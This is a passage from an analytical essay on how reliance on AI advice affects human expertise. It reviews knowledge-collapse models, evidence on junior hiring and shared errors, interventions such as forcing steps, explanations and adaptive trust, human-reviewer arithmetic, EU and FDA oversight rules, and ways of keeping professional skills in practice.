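In the model, a regulator can prevent shared knowledge from collapsing by adding random noise to the AI's advice. If shared knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator first blocks the advice entirely until people have rebuilt the knowledge, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy at the most beneficial level.

Acemoglu and colleagues judge such policies by average welfare in the very long run, so any harm during the temporary ban doesn't count. A hospital couldn't ignore that harm. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading, and a ban would presumably delay the diagnosis of many of those.

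Setting the cap would also be risky. In very large communities, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse, whenever collapse is possible. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high would therefore cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent, and nobody knows either level. Kallel and El Louadi add that accuracy has many dimensions, that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a limit. They think rules for particular professions would be more feasible.

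Pooling knowledge better is a safer remedy because it always raises welfare in the model, but it has diminishing returns. In large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share what they learn adds about the same amount to the AI accuracy the community can tolerate without losing its expertise.

### Experts who keep contributing

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and belongs to a single generation. Real communities also contain older people who put most of their effort into preserving knowledge and passing it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who keep supporting the young after they can no longer have children in every human population anthropologists have studied. A senior doctor who writes guidelines out of duty, or for her reputation, won't stop just because an AI has made individual cases easier.

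Robbins is right that a few such people would keep shared knowledge from falling to zero, but they might not keep it high. Suppose senior doctors in the earlier example contribute a tenth of what all doctors used to, and everyone else stops contributing. Shared knowledge then settles at the level in the table's fourth row, where doctors are right about both the disease and the patient in 45% of cases, slightly less often than before AI.

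The objection also assumes there will always be senior experts. People become experts only if they spend their earlier years learning the work. If AI does that work for them, the profession will eventually have senior doctors with little expertise to pass on.

Fetzer accepts the model's mechanism and thinks financial incentives make it worse. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, he argues that markets pay well for predictions about individuals and badly for checking claims, repeating studies and reasoning in public. He proposes that universities, public agencies and other civic bodies reward verification and keep knowledge where anyone can audit it. He also suggests that a similar collapse has already happened in skilled trades in the UK, because employers had little reason to train workers who could easily leave. He offers no data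 for this, but if he is right, poor incentives can cause a society to lose expertise even without AI.

### Knowledge that AI discovers

The basic model assumes that AI never adds to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption that evidence could most easily contradict, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They also note that AI could help people share what they know, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

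Mathematics is a stronger counterexample. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). They also cite AI systems that prove theorems using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

So the basic assumption is false for mathematics, and they make an exception for fields like it, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem that a computer has checked even if they can't follow the proof. A computer can't check in the same way whether a faint shadow will become a dangerous cancer. Even if an AI proposes a hypothesis quickly, researchers may have to follow patients for years to test it.

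When Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed amount of AI discovery to the model, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. Outside the model, an AI that gives better advice will probably also discover more, so shared knowledge could rise as the advice becomes more accurate. Whether this happens in medicine or law depends largely on how fast people can test what AI proposes, and the mathematical results are only weak evidence about that.

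### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The clearest sign that people contribute less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi describe a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general loss of interest in such sites is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

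Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia. Lyu and colleagues (2025), who include Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, found that people read and wrote less there on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on their companies' internal sites. If so, the knowledge has moved rather than disappeared. If an AI company trains its next model on those chats, other programmers may benefit from them. But they could get the knowledge only by asking the model, and couldn't read the discussion in which somebody pointed out that the first answer was wrong.

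Kallel and El Louadi propose testing the theory by checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This would test their own version, in which AI depends on the current stock of shared knowledge. In the original model, the AI's accuracy stays fixed while people lose the ability to use its advice. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at programming without disproving the original model. To test that model, researchers would need to measure what programmers understand.

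### How experts train their successors

Some expertise isn't in any textbook or website because people can't fully put it into words. An experienced radiologist may sense that a patch of tissue looks wrong before she can say why. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating junior work affects the way skills pass from experts to novices. Everyone in the model spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. An expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Because the best experts each train more than one novice, their methods spread and the economy grows.

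Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each working expert employs 1.7 novices, as in one of Ide's illustrations. The top 59% of experts can then train all the novices. If an AI takes over some routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer need find jobs with weaker ones, so the top 83% of experts now do the training. Every novice still has a job and a mentor, but the mentors are worse on average.

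With the other values in this illustration, output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do routine tasks better than novices and more experts are at work. But growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period. The discount rate implies that each period is about ten years. After three periods, output is the same as it would have been without the automation, and after that it is lower.

Novices would pay to keep working with the best experts if they could, because the experience will make them more productive later. In the model, they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it can't verify or repossess. They can offer at most to work for free, which is less attractive when an AI can do the same work. The best experts therefore replace novices with AI without considering what those novices would have learned and taught to others.

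Ide also notes that the outcome could reverse if automation saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects at once and employ more novices in total. New kinds of work that need junior staff would have the same effect. The model also assumes that only people can pass on tacit knowledge. The trial with patent lawyers suggests that senior lawyers can gain some judgment from working with AI, but it does not show whether AI could replace a mentor for juniors.

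### Whether employers are hiring fewer young people

Ide's mechanism can operate without a fall in junior employment, but a large fall would more obviously threaten the supply of future experts. The best-known evidence on junior employment comes from US payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyse these records in the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and summarise the results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier.

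Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Ide worries about this combination, in which employers want more expertise but give fewer people the chance to acquire it.

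Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports on research that offers another explanation, that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. The US gap remains after controlling for exposure to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

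Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively had no clear difference in total employment. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer places to fill, so hiring can fall by more than the number of people learning on the job.

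A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Ide cites a Danish study that found chatbots were widely used but had little measurable effect on earnings.

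Even if AI caused the whole American gap, fewer junior jobs would not be evidence of lost expertise. The juniors who remain might get more of their seniors' attention, and those turned away might learn elsewhere. Many jobs exposed to AI also don't lead to a profession like medicine or law. To find a loss, researchers would have to test how well recent entrants work without AI and compare them with earlier entrants at the same career stage.

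A shortage of experts would also take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, so about 33 retire each year and 33 newly qualified people replace them. If only 27 qualify each year instead, the profession will still have about 94% of its experts after ten years and 81% after thirty. Whether this matters depends on how much of the work AI can do by then. If the missing experts are still needed, the profession can't quickly replace people it failed to train decades earlier.

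### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose three doctors review a difficult yes-or-no case and go with the majority answer. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A new AI is right 95% of the time, and all three decide to follow it.

| | Doctors judge independently | Doctors all follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor is right | 90% | 95% |
| The majority is right | 97.2% | 95% |
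| The doctors disagree | 27% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5% |

The group has become less accurate even though each doctor has become more accurate. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out because two doctors who are right outvote one who is wrong, but no one is left to outvote a mistake that all three make. The doctors have also lost the disagreements that used to show them which cases needed another look. Cases that got past them because all three were wrong have risen from 1 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000.

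Most patients see only one doctor, and they are better off if that doctor follows the AI. Deference harms patients who get the same wrong answer from a second doctor, and institutions that rely on disagreement to find mistakes. In court, for example, if the lawyers on both sides and the judge's staff all use one model and it misses a precedent, there may be nobody left to bring it up.

Complete agreement is an extreme case. Doctors as stubborn as those in the kidney-disease trial will keep some of their right answers when an AI is wrong. Doctors' own errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since many doctors learned from the same textbooks. Shared errors do have one advantage: a single update can correct them everywhere, while doctors with different bad habits have to be corrected one by one, but somebody has to find the shared error first, and that is harder when nobody disagrees.

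Using several AI systems instead of one could help prevent this loss. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who learn partly from an AI trained on their own beliefs. AI systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. If an AI updates too quickly on people's current beliefs, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning.

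A population that copies too much can also fail to notice when the world changes. Copying saves effort, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the answer is still right, until copying is no better than working things out alone. Anthropologists call this Rogers' paradox. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which people could copy an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained unless people whose copied answer had failed could then learn the right one themselves. Doctors can do this only if they find out that the answer failed and still have the skill to work out a better one.

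### Skills a society can afford to lose

People have worried about lost skills before and have usually been wrong. Kallel and El Louadi cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. People came to memorise less, but they could store and share far more. Calculators didn't ruin mathematics either. On this view, a society that stops practising a skill because a machine does it better gains more than it loses, and the past false alarms are a reason to doubt the current one about AI.

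The history is a good reason to doubt predictions of general decline. But Kallel and El Louadi themselves point out that AI can replace people's reasoning itself, whereas writing stored the results of that reasoning and calculators did one narrow part of it.

The reply doesn't cover the skills people need to check the AI when expert judgment is the only standard, as it is for an ambiguous contract clause. A society could in principle let most radiologists lose their skill if it kept its pathologists, who can check the AI's reading of a scan against a biopsy, but there is no similar test for the AI's reading of a contract.

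It also doesn't cover the skills people use to deal with something new. Someone has to notice that a group of patients doesn't fit any known disease, or that the system is making mistakes on images from a new scanner. A skill that looks obsolete may also be how people learn one they still need. For example, an AI can do the dull work of reading ordinary scans, but reading them is how a resident learns what normal tissue looks like.

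Finally, a society can't safely drop a skill it would need when a system fails, unless it has a backup that doesn't depend on the people who lost the skill. The accountants who forgot routine tasks had relied on an excellent system until it was gone. They could presumably relearn the tasks from other accountants who still knew them. If the whole profession had used the same system for a generation, there might have been nobody left to teach them.

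## Ways to improve reliance and keep skills in use

Most attempts to improve people's use of AI change what they see on the screen, or when they see it. Researchers have tested many such changes, usually in short experiments, but they have tested few ways of keeping people skilled. The two aims can conflict, because a change that makes doctors more accurate today may give them less practice.

### Answering first and other forcing steps

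A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. With AI, the simplest is to withhold the advice until the person has answered. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this step online, along with a 30-second wait for the advice and a button people had to click to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

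| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that people with a forcing step were right on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. That small loss may be due to chance, but it would explain why resisting more bad advice didn't raise overall accuracy. Results for the three steps didn't clearly differ, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

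Participants also found the systems with forcing steps more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's workload and worsen their performance. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing steps may have increased automation bias. Teaching doctors to interrupt their own thinking may not work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) in which forcing strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis.

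Answering before seeing a strong AI's opinion could slightly reduce accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The main reason to ask for a first answer may be that it gives the doctor practice and records her own judgment. But the kidney specialists and their colleagues did worse on their first answers than doctors who had no AI, perhaps because they knew help was coming. A first answer is better practice if the doctor knows someone will score it.

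### Confidence figures and explanations

An AI can also display a confidence level, so that people can rely on it more when it is more likely to be right. This is easy to add, but it works only if the confidence is calibrated, which a hospital has to check on its own patients and again after each update. People also have to use the figure. In Buçinca's study, participants who saw the AI's confidence level whenever that level was low did no better than those who saw only its explanation.

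Explanations are supposed to help people notice when the AI's reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, cited in Bokov and colleagues) tested this in a randomised trial in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations of its predictions. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

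The explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points of lost accuracy, which could be chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of nearly 3 points to a recovery of 7. Even a 7-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased AI than without any AI.

In another experiment, adding explanations to an AI's good advice made little difference to accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

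How an AI explains its answer can matter more than whether it explains it at all. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a study by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with or without a language model. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer. Physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses did worse than those who saw step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to thinking in such lists.

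An explanation can help and harm at once, as citations do. When the dermatologists using CORA were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they judged that a source supported it, and 34% if they judged that none did. Chanda and colleagues found that this was a sensible cue to use, since CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. But doctors were also most likely to accept wrong answers when those answers seemed to have support. Telling doctors to ignore citations would make them miss good advice. It would be better to check whether each source supports the answer before showing it to them.

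### Help that adapts to the user's trust

A doctor who believes everything an AI suggests needs different help from one who ignores it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 written cases. For each case, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, gave a final diagnosis and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right about 71% of the time, and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time.

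Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They could see the AI's calibrated confidence throughout, but this did not eliminate either kind of error.

The researchers then made the AI adapt its explanations to the doctor's trust. If her trust fell below 5, it gave reasons for its diagnosis, and if her trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong. They also tested this with lay people answering science questions. Supporting reasons reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and counterarguments reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions in those cases became more accurate. Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always giving supporting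 reasons made the doctors less accurate.

In a separate test with lay people, a forced 10-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message saying the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

Each condition included only 20 doctors, who learned the right answer immediately, unlike radiologists in breast screening. They also had to report their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

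The AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors, so trust of 9 or 10 was too high. But if an AI is right 99% of the time, that much trust may be justified, and regular counterarguments could talk a doctor out of good advice. The system should respond to the gap between the doctor's trust and the AI's reliability on the case, which is harder to measure than trust alone.

### Testing people and AI together

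Before installing an AI, a hospital can test how its staff behave when the system is wrong. Morey and colleagues call their version of this test Joint Activity Testing. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked with no AI, with its prediction of an emergency, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

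Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than alone when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Some of the misleading predictions came in cases that nurses without AI found easy. The AI's notes didn't protect people from its bad predictions, and notes shown without predictions had a similar but weaker effect.

Misleading predictions hurt performance more than correct ones improved it, but the AI could still help on average. If every prediction were one of these two kinds, with effects in the middle of each range, average performance would fall only if more than about 36% were misleading. An average could still hide a few catastrophic mistakes, so Morey and colleagues want hospitals to look separately at cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. They admit that this is slow and expensive and requires expertise. A hospital can use the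 results to identify cases that need a second reader, though testing alone doesn't improve anyone's reliance on the AI.

### Whether a required reviewer helps

The usual safeguard against AI errors is to have a person approve each decision. If she is less accurate than the system, she can still improve its results, provided that

AI errors she corrects > right AI verdicts she overturns.

As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has to overrule it more sparingly to improve its results. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 scans and the reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 errors. She helps only if she overturns fewer than 20 of the 950 right verdicts, or about 2%. If an update makes the AI right on 990 scans and she still corrects two-fifths of its errors, she helps only if she overturns fewer than 4 right verdicts, or about 0.4%.

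The pathologists using PulmoFoundation would have failed this test because they rejected its correct diagnoses far more often than they corrected its errors. They were making their own diagnoses rather than reviewing the AI's. Peng and colleagues suggest that the pathologists might have done better if told to overrule only obvious mistakes.

A hospital doesn't need the same policy for every kind of case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* focuses on auditing how far clinicians' errors overlap with a language model's. Together with their relative accuracy, this overlap can determine which of three arrangements is best:

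- **Deference:** the AI is more accurate, and clinicians usually miss the same cases it does. A routine check takes time and catches little.
- **Scrutiny:** clinicians are more accurate on this kind of case. They should decide for themselves and treat the AI's verdict as something to verify.
- **Joint review:** the two make different mistakes. When they disagree, the case should get a second look, even if the AI is more accurate overall.

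The same software can need closer checking on some tasks than on others. Pathologists working without PulmoFoundation made most of the same mistakes it did, which favours deference on that set of diagnoses. But the software often predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes when it hadn't, so those predictions need scrutiny.

To measure how much clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's, the hospital needs their unaided verdicts on cases whose outcomes it knows. It also has to repeat the audit, because clinicians may lose skill. If they do, they will share more of the AI's errors, and the audit results will increasingly favor deference. Deferring could be the right choice after each audit even though the policy was making clinicians less able to catch the AI's errors, which is the reason for having them review its output.

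Reviewers also do work that accuracy figures don't measure. They can stop a system that is failing on images from a new scanner, add what the patient told them, and take responsibility for the decision. A reviewer can do this without being better than the AI at ordinary cases, but she has to recognise unusual ones.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. *Article 14* requires the companies that supply these systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, "to remain aware" of automation bias, and to override the output or stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

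These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which the National Law Review explains include medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

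Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act makes the provider responsible for making people aware of automation bias, though many of its causes arise in the workplace. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read. The Act does require the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that someone was biased requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

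That research gives little reason to think awareness alone will help much. Planted errors misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to test how well overseers perform without the system, or whether they improve its results.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem through its decisions about which software to regulate as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images is always a device. Other software that advises health professionals can avoid device regulation if it meets several criteria. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) recommends telling professionals in plain language how the software works, what data its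 developers used, how well it performed in studies and whether any patient information is missing.

The FDA's guidance says automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because people don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails this criterion. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of an earlier statement that such software also automatically fails a different criterion. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but it doesn't explain how it will decide whether other options are appropriate.

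The guidance is not binding, and it concerns whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they do. CORA gave dermatologists citations to review, but some read them and still gave up correct answers. Doctors also need to keep their expertise to understand the basis they are reviewing.

### Measures for keeping skills in use

Rules for using AI in a single decision don't ensure that anyone will be able to make the next one without AI. Four main proposals aim to preserve that ability, and the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

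| Measure | What it gives people | Evidence that it protects skill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Practice at the whole task | No controlled trial | Less accurate work while the AI is off |
| Regular unaided tests | A warning of decline and a reason to practise | No controlled trial | Staff time and cases with known answers |
| Simulator practice | Experience of rare failures | Long use in aviation, but no trial among AI users | Equipment and time |
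| Tutors that withhold answers | Practice at reasoning | A school trial in which hints prevented most of the harm to learning | Slower help and careful design |

Only the tutors have support from a randomised trial with AI, and that trial tested whether pupils learned maths, not whether professionals kept a skill they already had. For scheduled practice, there is encouraging evidence from Japanese endoscopists who alternated between rooms with and without AI, since nobody's unaided detection appeared to decline. But the study had no group that always used AI, so alternation may not have been the reason. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who did a fifth of tasks without AI still ended up with less than a third of full skill.

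Unaided tests only measure skill, but they make it easier to judge whether other methods preserve it. Ideally, a hospital should test its doctors before it installs an AI and again afterwards on equally difficult cases. Doctors have a reason to take the test honestly if failing it leads to retraining, but if they could lose their jobs, they may study for the test and neglect the skills it leaves out.

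Airlines have the longest experience of deliberately maintaining a skill that machines have mostly taken over. In 2013, after flight data showed an increase in errors by pilots flying by hand, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually when their workload was low. The alert was advisory, but US rules also require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings.

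These rules show that such practice is feasible across an industry, but not how much skill it preserves, because no comparable group of airline pilots has gone without it. Casner found that pilots kept their manual skills better than their ability to diagnose a failure, which suggests that practising the routine task isn't enough. For radiologists, the equivalent of the unreliable airspeed exercise would be a set of scans that mixes cases where the AI is confidently wrong with cases where it is right, so that they practise noticing its failures as well as reading scans.

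### What practice costs patients now

A pilot can choose a clear day to practise flying by hand, with a colleague watching and the autopilot available, at almost no added risk to passengers. But if a hospital switches off a useful AI so that a doctor can practise, her patients may receive worse care.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and examines a fifth of them without AI. If the MASAI results apply, it would find about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women in that group than it would with AI, or roughly 3 fewer a year. Some, but not all, of these cancers would have been harmless. The women screened without AI would bear the risk, while most of the benefit of better-trained radiologists would go to future patients. The clinic would find that hard to justify to these women, particularly without a trial showing that examining a fifth of patients without AI is enough to preserve radiologists'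 skill.

The clinic could avoid most of this conflict by having the radiologist read a scan alone and record her verdict, then see the AI's before anyone acts on hers. The patient would still get the AI's help, and the clinic would learn how often the radiologist is right without it. The main drawback would be time. Reading every scan alone first would use up much of the time that AI support saved in MASAI, so the clinic might do it only for a random sample. If the unaided reading took an extra minute, doing this for a fifth of the scans would add about 33 hours a year to her work.

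Old scans with known outcomes are safer still. They can include far more cancers than a normal week's work, and the radiologist can learn at once whether she was right instead of waiting years. The clinic can also test radiologists as they practise. But finding six cancers among 1,000 scans is a different task from reading a selected set, and a radiologist may look harder when she knows it is an exercise. Some unaided reading of current scans would still be useful, as long as the AI checks them afterwards.

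This is harder to arrange for colonoscopy, because recordings give an endoscopist only part of the practice she needs. The software could wait a few seconds before marking a growth, to give her a chance to find it first. If the delay were too long, the growth might slip out of view, so researchers would need to test how many more growths are missed as well as how much skill the delay preserves.

Hospitals have always let residents practice on work that a senior doctor would do better, and have protected patients by having the senior doctor check it. A resident could read a scan alone and explain her conclusion before her supervisor or the AI corrects it. This takes longer than letting her approve the AI's report, and the hospital has to pay for the extra time even though she may later work at another hospital.
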